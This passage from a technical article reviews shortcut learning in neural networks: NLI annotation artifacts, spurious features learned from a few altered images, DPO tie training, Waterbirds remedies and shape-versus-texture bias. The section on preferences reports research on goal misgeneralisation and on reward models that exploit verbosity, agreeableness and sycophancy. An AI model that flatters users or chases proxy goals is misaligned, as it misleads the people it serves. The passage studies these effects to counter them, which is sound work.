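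The scene reveals which team made a recording, and the team narrows down the task. Xing and colleagues work out how strong this link is in a simple case. Two teams contribute equally and have no task or camera viewpoint in common. Within each team's data, task and viewpoint are independent. The normalised mutual information between task and viewpoint, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other, is then

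$$\bar I = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

where *C* adds up the entropies, in bits, of the tasks and viewpoints within each team's data. If each team records one task from one viewpoint, *C* is 0 and the link is perfect. If each records four equally common tasks from four equally common viewpoints, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, *C* is 8, and the link falls to a third. More episodes of the same kind would not change it at all. Sharing tasks and viewpoints between the teams weakens the link further, and complete overlap removes it.

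Experiments in simulation mostly supported this. Policies relied less on viewpoint when each half of the training data was more varied or when the halves were closer together. But when Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving every task its own, one policy's success rate on new combinations dropped to zero. The extra viewpoints had split the data into ten small datasets, each with a viewpoint that identified its task.

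They also trained a real robot arm, starting from a strong existing policy called π₀. In training, the robot saw each of two tasks from only one of two cameras, and the test swapped the cameras. The shortcut score is a human rating of the robot's tendency to do the task that was paired with that camera view in training.

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each task from its own camera | 0.6 | 20% |
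| The same, plus a third object filmed from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| The same, plus generated images of each task from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object is the more surprising remedy, because it added no examples of the original tasks from the missing viewpoints, but it did make the viewpoint a poor predictor of the right movement. The experiment was small, though, and Xing and colleagues did not establish which correlations policies trained on the full collection use.

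### Words that give away the answer

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the second sentences for the main training sets had habits, such as adding a negation to write a contradiction. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan et al., 2018) reported that a simple classifier got about 67% of one popular dataset right from the second sentence alone, where guessing would get about a third. A year later, McCoy and colleagues released HANS, a test made of sentence pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but often doesn't follow from it. For example, "The lawyer smiled" doesn't follow from "The judge near the lawyer smiled", but a model that relies on shared words will answer that it does.

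A trained model may not use a word that predicts the label in a dataset. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automatically identifies which predictive patterns a model uses. A large language model proposes surface patterns and writes each as a small program that returns true or false for any text. Statistical tests then select the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. Finally, a language model rewrites examples to remove each pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences, and the method measures how much the classifier's prediction changes.

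They applied this to two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on MNLI, a large inference dataset. Of ten patterns in the data, BERT used nine and RoBERTa used six. Neither classifier relied on the pattern of an "always" or "every" in the first sentence with a "never" or "no" in the second, even though it strongly predicted contradiction, with an odds ratio of 10.

Better pretraining appears to help against some shortcuts but not others. On HANS, where guessing gives 50%, BERT scored about 52% and RoBERTa 74%. The two models have nearly the same design, but RoBERTa was pretrained on much more text, so it may have had better core features to draw on. RoBERTa did slightly worse than BERT at detecting toxic comments, where the spurious feature is a mention of a group, such as a religion. Its worst-group accuracy was 56%, compared with 59% for BERT, whose average accuracy was 93%.

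Retraining on data balanced with the discovered patterns raised BERT's HANS score to 65% and both classifiers' worst-group accuracy on toxic comments to about 72%. No single method worked best on both tasks.

BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019 and are tiny by 2026 standards. Large language models learn inference mostly from general text rather than from one crowdsourced dataset, so these scores are weak evidence of how they would perform. Most evidence on shortcuts in newer models comes from the stage when developers train them on people's preferences.

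### How few examples are enough

The word cues in MNLI appear in thousands of examples, but networks can pick up a spurious feature from far fewer. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a pattern, such as a small square or a layer of fixed random noise, to a few training images of one class. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how often this raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 0.1. With the strongest noise pattern, one to three altered images in a training set of 50,000 or 60,000 were enough to produce a clear effect.

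Testing only on unaltered images would not have revealed this. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, accuracy on those images stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% in all the networks, whether they had trained on no altered images or a thousand. Accuracy on test images with the pattern began to fall more steeply when the training set contained around 10 to 100 altered images.

Natural features can have the same effect. Yang and colleagues took a dataset of objects in different settings, removed every training image with a given setting, such as autumn, and put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. They counted how often the network mistook other objects in that setting for that kind of object. Putting back ten images made a significant difference to this count in five of nine trials.

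Yang and colleagues' patterns are rare but have no exceptions, whereas the shortcut in the XOR proof had a few. Penalising large weights and adding noise to the inputs reduced the effect without removing it. Two methods for removing the influence of the altered images after training did not work.

### Goals learned from preferences

Shortcuts can also affect what a system aims for. In goal misgeneralisation, a trained agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

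A similar ambiguity arises when developers train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. People may prefer the more helpful answer, but that answer may also tend to be longer or more agreeable. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* lists verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy among the shortcuts that reward models exploit. In their search, Ravuru and Srivastava also found that length and formatting predicted the label in several sections of RewardBench 2, a collection of human preferences.

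*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method. DPO scores an answer by how much more probable training has made it, and pushes the preferred answer's score above the rejected answer's. The margin, *m*, is the gap between the two scores, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. Moya and colleagues assume that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features and that margins stay small.

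Take two features, quality and length, scaled so that the squared difference between the two answers in a pair averages 1 for each. Let $\mu_q$ and $\mu_l$ be the average lead of the preferred answer in quality and length, and let *r* be the average product of the two differences. With unlimited data, training then settles on the weights

$$w_q = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_q - r\mu_l}{1-r^2}, \qquad w_l = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_l - r\mu_q}{1-r^2}$$

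where β controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. If the leads are 0.6 and 0.4 and *r* is 0.3, the weights are 0.53 for quality and 0.24 for length, in units of 2/β. More data of the same kind brings the model closer to these values, not closer to zero for length.

Moya and colleagues conclude that spurious features generically get some weight. However, the weight on length is zero when $\mu_l = r\mu_q$, which holds if length predicts the preferred answer only because better answers tend to be longer.

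Their remedy is tie training, in which developers add pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features and label one answer in each pair as preferred at random. Since quality is equal, any margin between the two must come from spurious features. A margin of 2 gives a loss of 0.13 when the label agrees with it and 2.13 when it doesn't, an average of 1.13. A margin of zero gives a loss of 0.69 either way. Training therefore pushes the margin towards zero by reducing the weight on spurious features. If ties make up a quarter of the data in the example, and the squared difference in length averages 5 in these pairs, the weight on length falls from 0.24 to 0.09 and the weight on quality rises slightly, to 0.57.

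Neural networks don't satisfy the assumptions, but a small one behaved similarly. When Moya and colleagues reversed the spurious correlation, its accuracy was about 25% and stayed there as they increased the training data from 2,000 pairs to 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70%.

They also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to choose between invented hotels. Features such as price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Building age, lobby size and the number of employees were irrelevant, but they correlated closely with the right answer in training.

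| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Adding ties did not lower accuracy on the familiar data. Ties with little contrast in the spurious features raised accuracy under reversal only to 77%, so more training data alone does not explain the gain. Oddly, the model trained with ties did worse when the correlation was absent than when it was reversed. Leftover weight on spurious features can't easily explain this, so the test without the correlation may have been harder in some other way.

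Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, looked for the most useful ties to train on. Training on a tie has no effect if the model's margin on it is zero. Under their assumptions, the expected benefit of a tie with margin $m$ is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$, so a tie with a margin of 2 should help about twelve times as much as one with a margin of 0.5. On a similar hotel task with a reversed correlation, the 500 ties with the largest margins gave 92.1% accuracy, against 74.6% for 500 random ones. In a second task, the model had to prefer the safer of two answers, and in training the safer answer usually had more emojis. On pairs where the safer answer had fewer, accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

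In these experiments the researchers knew the spurious features and could construct ties that differed in them. With real preference data, the ties would have to come from human or AI judges, who make mistakes. A commenter on the forum post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* pointed out that nobody has direct access to which answers are good. Judges can at best pair answers that look equally good after careful inspection. According to the reply, tie training can't improve on the careful judge, but it would still reduce the weight a model gives to features that impress only a hasty one. Nobody has yet shown that tie training reduces sycophancy or verbosity in a large model trained on natural data.

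### When the correlation holds

The preference model also makes the two conditions for harm precise. If the core features behave as they did in training, the average margin changes in deployment by β times the weight on the spurious feature times the change in that feature's average lead. If either the weight or the change is zero, the average margin stays the same. In the example without ties, suppose preferred answers were longer by 0.4 on average in training but are shorter by 0.4 in deployment. The average margin falls by 47% but stays positive, because quality has enough weight to offset length. If the two weights were swapped, the average margin would become negative.

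A spurious feature can keep helping as long as the correlation persists. Bender and colleagues' biased network did well wherever machine and disease were related as they had been in training, and the hotel model trained on ordinary preferences was right 92% of the time on familiar data. If a developer can be sure that deployment will resemble training, removing such a feature may reduce accuracy.

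High accuracy of this kind may still be of little use. In Zech and colleagues' pooled data, a model could get much of its score by telling the hospitals apart. The pooled test matched the training data, but it differed from clinical use, where a doctor at Mount Sinai has to pick out the patients with pneumonia within one hospital. Identifying the hospital can't help with that, because the answer is the same for every patient there.

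Developers rarely know in advance how deployment will differ, but they can often judge a model by its in-distribution accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues (2021) compared large numbers of models and found that out-of-distribution accuracy rose nearly linearly with in-distribution accuracy for many shifts, such as a newly collected version of a familiar photograph dataset. The relation was weaker for some artificial corruptions of images and for tissue slides from a new hospital. Teney and colleagues (2022) showed that it can also be negative, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They argue that earlier comparisons missed such cases partly because of the models they included.

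These findings are compatible. A better model usually extracts more from every feature, so it keeps its lead when a shift makes all the images somewhat harder, but loses it when the shift breaks the correlation behind that lead, as happened with the background rule in the cow example. Zech and colleagues created this situation when they made pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital as at the other. Two models can also have almost the same in-distribution accuracy and still perform very differently after a shift. The hotel models trained with and without ties differed by 0.15 percentage points on in-distribution data and by 22.5 points once the correlation reversed.

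## Why training data alone cannot identify a shortcut

If two models are equally accurate on familiar data, neither a developer nor a training algorithm can use that data alone to determine which model relies on a spurious feature.

Suppose a dataset contains only cows on grass and camels on sand. A rule that uses the animal and a rule that uses the ground give the same answer on every image, so any loss function gives them the same score. A learner that assigns each rule a probability and updates it by Bayes' theorem faces the same problem. If *f* is the animal rule, *g* the ground rule and *D* the dataset, then

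$$\frac{P(f \mid D)}{P(g \mid D)} = \frac{P(f)}{P(g)} \cdot \frac{P(D \mid f)}{P(D \mid g)} = \frac{P(f)}{P(g)}$$

Both rules make the data equally probable, so training doesn't change the odds between them, and neither would a million more images of the same kind. Bell and Wang point out that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, so the problem isn't limited to two rules.

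The labels can't identify a shortcut because, as Steinmann and colleagues note, they don't specify the task. If every waterbird in a collection were pictured on water and every landbird on land, sorting the pictures by habitat would produce the same dataset as sorting them by type of bird. No procedure that uses only this dataset could determine which rule was intended.

When two features fit the training data equally well, something other than the data must determine which one the network uses. By default, this is the network's inductive bias, which tends to favour the more available feature. People can instead supply more information about the task or give the network a different inductive bias.

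### The no-free-lunch theorem

A small example illustrates Mitchell's argument that a learner needs some bias. Three yes-or-no features allow eight inputs, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for labelling those inputs yes or no. After a learner has seen the labels for six of the inputs, four rules still fit. For each of the two unseen inputs, two of these rules give yes and two give no, so a learner with no preference among the four can only guess.

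David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, from the 1990s, generalises this. Every learning algorithm has the same accuracy on inputs outside its training set when averaged over all possible rules with equal weight. In the small case, that average is 50%.

Some algorithms can do better than others on real tasks, despite the no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem averages performance over all possible labellings with equal weight, and almost all labellings of a large set of images have no pattern. Real tasks are not a random draw from all possible labellings. The theorem also gives no reason to think that human preferences are the right ones to add.

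Shortcuts are a narrower problem than the one described by the no free lunch theorem. The theorem concerns inputs the learner hasn't seen, and enough data would eventually cover them all. But if cows never stand on sand where the developer collects images, even unlimited images from that source will not include a cow on sand.

### Waterbirds and its 240 exceptions

Waterbirds, the standard benchmark for these remedies, does include some exceptions. In its training set, Sagawa and colleagues put about 95% of each kind of bird on the matching background and the rest on the mismatched one.

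| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The background gives the wrong answer for 240 of the 4,795 training images, so a rule based only on the background would get 95% of them right, while a rule based on the bird could get them all right. But a large network can also fit the training data perfectly by using the background for most images and memorising the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary network classified every training image correctly, despite its poor worst-group accuracy on the test set.

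In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) show the same thing in a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and 1,200 features of pure noise. With ordinary training, the model used the spurious feature to fit most examples and the noise to memorise the rest.

### Optimising for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, in which the 56 waterbirds on land have a weight of about 1.2%. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

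$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, $n_g$ for the number of training examples in group *g*, and ℓ for the loss on one example. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with a high loss, and scales each update by the weight of the example's group.

Training to minimise the worst group's loss isn't enough on its own. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so it is already close to optimal under both this objective and the usual average loss, even if it has memorised the exceptions to the shortcut. With standard settings, group DRO, which uses the worst-group objective, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9% but left it at 41.1% on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits.

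Sagawa and colleagues then added a much stronger penalty on large weights, so that the network could no longer fit every training image. Ordinary training fit the rare images poorly, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 21.3%. Group DRO reached 84.6%, and 90.5% when they added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the group's number of training images, to allow for greater overfitting in small groups. The best value of *C* was 2, which adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

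The groups don't have to be exactly right to improve worst-group accuracy. On the portraits, where gender is the spurious feature, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

### Rebalancing the data

A simpler remedy is to discard images until all the groups are the same size. On Waterbirds this leaves four groups of 56 images, or 224 in total, which is less than 5% of the training set. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on such a subset reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, compared with 87.1% for group DRO, but the difference was within the margin of error.

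Developers can also keep all the images and sample the rare groups more often. This gave 87.6%, but it depends on preventing memorisation. When Idrissi and colleagues limited their comparison to weakly regularised networks, the average score over four datasets fell by 12 points with resampling and by 1.5 points with discarding images. Discarding removes most of the images that made the background useful.

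Rebalancing did less well on MultiNLI (also called MNLI), the inference dataset in which negation words are correlated with the contradiction label. Group DRO scored 78.0%, while discarding data to balance the groups scored 68.9%. Most of the sentences contain no negation, so the spurious feature is of limited use, and removing it by balancing the groups discards a great deal of data.

### Retraining only the last layer

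Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, kept the network and replaced only its final layer. They first trained it in the ordinary way on all the data. They then froze everything except the final layer, which turns the network's features into a label, and trained a new one on a small held-out set with equal groups. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. (Both this paper and Idrissi and colleagues' swap the two kinds of bird when they list the group sizes.)

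The method works because the network has already learned to recognise the birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% for an ordinary network, and from 38.4% to 94% for a network trained on data with no exceptions. This fits Tsoy and Konstantinov's finding that the final layer accounts for most core feature forgetting.

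These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder core feature in the bottom half. They could usually recover the core feature from these networks, but not reliably when the digit predicted the label perfectly and the core feature was whether the bottom half showed a car or a truck.

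Retraining the last layer also leaves the spurious feature in the network. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that on medical data the method could improve results for the worst group but remained susceptible to spurious correlations. Group DRO trains the whole network, but it may leave the spurious feature there too. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, took a group DRO network with 86.3% worst-group accuracy on the portraits, froze its features and trained a new final layer on the original unbalanced data. Worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, almost the same as the 40.0% they got with an ordinary network's features. They caution that the new layer's training procedure may explain part of the drop.

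Recent experiments give similar results for last-layer retraining and more varied ones for group DRO. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, with average accuracy in brackets. It includes new runs from *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026).

| Study | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
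| Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 | 63.7% (97.0%) | 91.4% (93.5%) | – |
| Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022 | 74.9% (98.1%) | – | 92.9% (94.2%) |
| Roder and Schweighofer, 2026 | 74.9% (93.6%) | 82.2% (94.8%) | 90.7% (94.3%) |
| Deng and colleagues, 2026 | 79.0% (91.2%) | 88.8% (94.0%) | 91.3% (93.3%) |

The averages aren't all comparable, because the two older studies weight each group by its share of the training data and Roder and Schweighofer do not. This weighting favours networks that use the background. Progress on this benchmark has been slow since 2022, and *SAGE* (2026) still lists the 92.9% as the best result among methods that use group labels. Scores also depend heavily on the set-up. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), which uses Waterbirds and CelebA, worst-group accuracy under ordinary training ranges from 20% to 84%.

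### Without any exceptions

Roder and Schweighofer also trained the networks again without the 240 images, so that the data contained no exceptions.

| Method | Worst group, with exceptions | Worst group, without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Background swapping | about 93% | about 92% |

When every training bird appeared on its usual background, group DRO and last-layer retraining did worse than ordinary training. Both methods give more weight to rare groups, and this training set had none. Ordinary training scored 33.4%, whereas a rule based only on the background would score zero. Because bird and background predicted the label equally well in the training images, the difference must come from the network's existing biases, including whatever it learned in pretraining.

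Background swapping, Roder and Schweighofer's own method, creates the missing examples. They made masks for 287 images by marking which squares of a coarse grid contained the bird, then trained a small network to mask the rest. A generative model filled the holes where the birds had been, and they pasted each bird onto randomly chosen backgrounds. The resulting counterfactual examples show what the same bird would look like somewhere else. The quality of the filling hardly mattered. Masks that missed parts of the bird did much more damage than masks that included some background, presumably because they left pieces of the bird in the scenery.

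Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, also exceeded 90% without any exceptions. They pasted each object onto many random backgrounds and averaged the network's internal representations of these images, which mostly cancels the backgrounds out. They then trained the network to produce this average for the object on any background. Their method can work with as few as 50 cut-out objects. For Waterbirds, however, they took the birds and backgrounds from the same two photo collections that Sagawa and colleagues used, so the test is easier than one with unfamiliar material.

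Pretraining on a huge range of images is not a reliable substitute. Without further training, CLIP and SigLIP 2, two models that match images with text, scored only about 51% on the worst group in Zaazou and Thomas's tests. Qwen3-VL, a model that can follow written instructions, scored 70.6% when Roder and Schweighofer told it to ignore the background, and much lower without that instruction.

Both swapping image backgrounds and telling a model to ignore them rely on a person knowing that the background is irrelevant to the task. If the task were to sort the same pictures by habitat, swapping backgrounds would destroy the feature that determines the correct label.

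### Group labels in the validation set

Developers also use group information when they choose a model. They train many versions with different settings, such as the learning rate and number of training steps, and keep the one that does best on a validation set. If they choose by worst-group accuracy, they need to know the group of every validation image, even if the training algorithm never uses group information.

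Idrissi and colleagues measured how much this matters by trying 50 combinations of settings for each method and choosing the best combination in two ways. The figures are worst-group accuracies averaged over four datasets.

| Method | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Discarding to equal groups | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% |

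Ordinary training with group labels only in the validation set scored higher (73.5%) than group DRO with group labels only in the training set (65.6%). This may also help explain why, in the table of Waterbirds results, group DRO scored higher for Deng and colleagues (88.8%), who selected models by worst-group accuracy, than for Roder and Schweighofer (82.2%), who selected them by average accuracy.

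On Waterbirds, even average validation accuracy can reveal the shortcut, because Sagawa and colleagues put half of each kind of bird on each background in the validation set. A model that uses only the background therefore scores 50% on that set. They note that a validation set split from the training data in the usual way would have the same skew.

Kirichenko and colleagues observed in 2022 that virtually all methods in this field used group-labelled data to choose their settings, including those that trained without it. Newer papers are more open about this. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts methods by whether they need group labels for training, only for validation, or not at all, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) marks the same distinction in its results. The requirements of the main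 remedies are:

| Remedy | What people have to supply |
|---|---|
| Group DRO, rebalancing | The group of every training image, some exceptions, and usually a validation set with group labels |
| Last-layer retraining | A small held-out set with group labels and enough exceptions to balance it |
| Background swapping | A few hundred rough masks, and the knowledge that the background is irrelevant |

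### The standard for a human-like bias

All these remedies require someone to have identified the spurious feature, at least roughly. A human-like bias would be worth having if it worked without that knowledge. Waterbirds without its exceptions is a demanding test of this, because the bias would have to raise worst-group accuracy well above the 33% of ordinary training without masks, group labels, or instructions about backgrounds.

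A bias that does depend on knowing the shortcut could still be useful if it took less work than labelling. That is hard to achieve when the shortcut is a background, since 287 rough masks raised worst-group accuracy by nearly 60 points. It is easier when exceptions to the shortcut are hard to find or nobody can cut the spurious feature out of the input. At the rate in Waterbirds, someone would have to look through about 1,100 waterbirds to find 56 on land.

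In either case, the researchers would have to choose their settings without group labels. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, using group labels to choose settings improved ordinary training by 15.6 points, more than many new methods gain.

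## Shape, texture and the tests that compare networks with people

The best-known human-like bias that might help networks is the preference for shape. People identify objects far more by shape than by size or texture. The belief that image networks rely more on texture than on shape comes largely from an experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018).

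### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one kind of object and the texture of another. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of a second. Repainting a photograph of a cat with the texture of elephant skin, for example, produces a cat with grey, wrinkled skin. A ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, labelled the original photograph a tabby cat with 71% confidence and the combined picture an Indian elephant with 64%.

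The test used 1,280 of these cue-conflict images from 16 everyday categories. People saw each one for 0.3 seconds, followed by a patch of visual noise to limit further processing, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Geirhos and colleagues didn't mention shape or texture in the instructions, and they told participants that there was no right or wrong answer. The shape bias is the share of shape answers among those that match either cue:

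$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The networks also did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture. But the networks had trained only on photographs, so the unfamiliar style could explain that result. Geirhos and colleagues designed the cue-conflict images to avoid this problem.

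Results from a modified ResNet-50 also suggest that networks can manage without overall shape. The network could only combine evidence from patches of 9 × 9 pixels, which are too small to contain the outline of a cat. Its top five guesses included the right ImageNet label 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary version.

The formula ignores every answer that matches neither cue. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) later tested a ResNet-50 in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. It chose the shape label for 11.7% of the images and the texture label for 48.4%, which gives a shape bias of 19.5%, but about 40% of its answers matched neither cue. In principle, a network could score 100% by choosing the shape label for one image and neither label for the rest.

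### Where the texture bias comes from

Hermann and colleagues tested whether convolutional networks have trouble learning shape by training them on images with conflicting shape and texture, using one or the other as the label. The fairest comparison used large letters made up of small copies of another letter, since both cues are then letters and differ only in scale. The networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. Hermann and colleagues concluded that the texture bias comes mainly from training on ImageNet.

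One cause was that developers usually train the network on random crops of each photograph, some as small as 8% of the image. A crop of a dog's flank, for example, shows the fur but not the dog's outline. Taking crops from the centre instead raised the ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, though its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

Changing the look of the training images had a larger effect. Hermann and colleagues distorted the colours of half the images, then added further changes one after another.

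| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur and noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + stronger changes and longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The sketches test robustness to out-of-distribution images, and accuracy on them did not closely follow shape bias, the standard measure of how human-like a network is. Colour distortion alone produced most of the gain on sketches but raised shape bias by only 6 points. The last row has a shape bias 13.5 points above the row before it, yet its accuracy was no better on sketches and lower on photographs.

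Geirhos and colleagues had already shown that a ResNet-50 could reach a shape bias of 81% after training on images repainted in the style of random paintings. So by 2020 there was good evidence that texture bias was not a fixed property of convolutional networks. The claim that networks trained on ordinary photographs rely mainly on texture was accepted for longer.

### Removing one cue at a time

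Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three faults in the cue-conflict test. First, the texture images also contained colours and pieces of outline. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues had often used pictures of many copies side by side, so their "bottle texture" contained many bottles. Second, style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which gave it more area than the shape. Third, the icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

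Burgert and colleagues also object to using a forced choice between cues to infer how much a network relies on each one. A network may follow the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues and still do well when that cue is missing. They instead weakened one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. To disrupt local shape, the shape of parts, they used a 6 × 6 grid. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons.

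The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs. ResNet-50 appears twice, once with basic training and once with a modern training recipe. ConvNeXt V2 is a newer convolutional network, and the CLIP model learned from images paired with text.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
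| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The second claim is well supported. Better training, with no change to the network's design, closed 70% of the gap between ResNet-50 and people on images without local shape. But some newer networks, such as MobileNetV3 and one version of EfficientNet, kept less than 25% of their accuracy on those images.

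The comparison between local shape and texture is weaker because the two treatments were not equally severe. Burgert and colleagues found that a smoothing filter with nearly the same settings left about 52% of the texture in an image, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left 18% of the shape. The basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when roughly half the texture was gone. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. Geirhos and colleagues' patch-based networks did well on ImageNet with patches of 33 × 33 pixels, slightly smaller than the pieces in the 6 × 6 grid, so the pieces probably contain plenty of information. The false edges may therefore have caused some of ResNet-50's drop to 28%.

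The disagreement is also partly about words. In Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte said that texture can be thought of as "shape at a fine scale". On this view, what Burgert and colleagues call local shape could be coarse texture.

A narrower version of the original claim holds despite both criticisms. Older networks with basic training depend more than people do on small-scale image features, whether one calls these texture or local shape. When texture is reduced, these networks lose 20% in accuracy and people lose 2%. Networks with better training or more varied data come much closer to people on both measures.

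Neither experiment provides much evidence about whether networks can use global form. People kept 97% of their accuracy when the photographs were in nine shuffled pieces, so recognising these objects evidently depends little on the overall arrangement of their parts. To test whether networks can use global form, researchers need images in which the arrangement matters.

### Recognising the whole figure

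Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) took silhouettes that networks had classified correctly and altered them in two ways. First, they rearranged the parts, which destroyed the overall form but kept many of the local edges. People's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. Second, they altered the local contours and kept the overall form. People had no difficulty with these images, but the networks failed.

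Nicholas Baker and James Elder continued this work in 2022 with figures they called Frankensteins, which were objects taken apart and put back together the wrong way. EEDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don't Match Human Visual Processing* reports that the figures confused people but not networks. Changes to training and architecture meant to make networks more brain-like did not help, according to AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022). Elder speculated that networks would need to train on a wider range of tasks than naming objects.

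Some newer networks do better. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested 86 models on pairs of images that arrange the same local textures into two different kinds of object. A model got credit only if it recognised both. The best models included DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, and SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP, which learn from images and text. Blocking connections between distant parts of the image abolished the models' ability to recognise both objects.

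Contour integration, the ability to join separate fragments into one outline, provides another test. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, broke up the outlines of everyday objects and tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on them. There were 12 categories, so guessing gives 8.3%. They tested some networks as they were, and also gave networks a new output layer that they had fitted to 120 fragmented images. The curves that they drew through the results give these approximate accuracies:

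| Share of fragments shown | People | Networks with a new output layer | Unmodified networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 25% | 7% |
| 35% | 52% | 35% | 11% |
| 100% | 83% | 44% | 15% |

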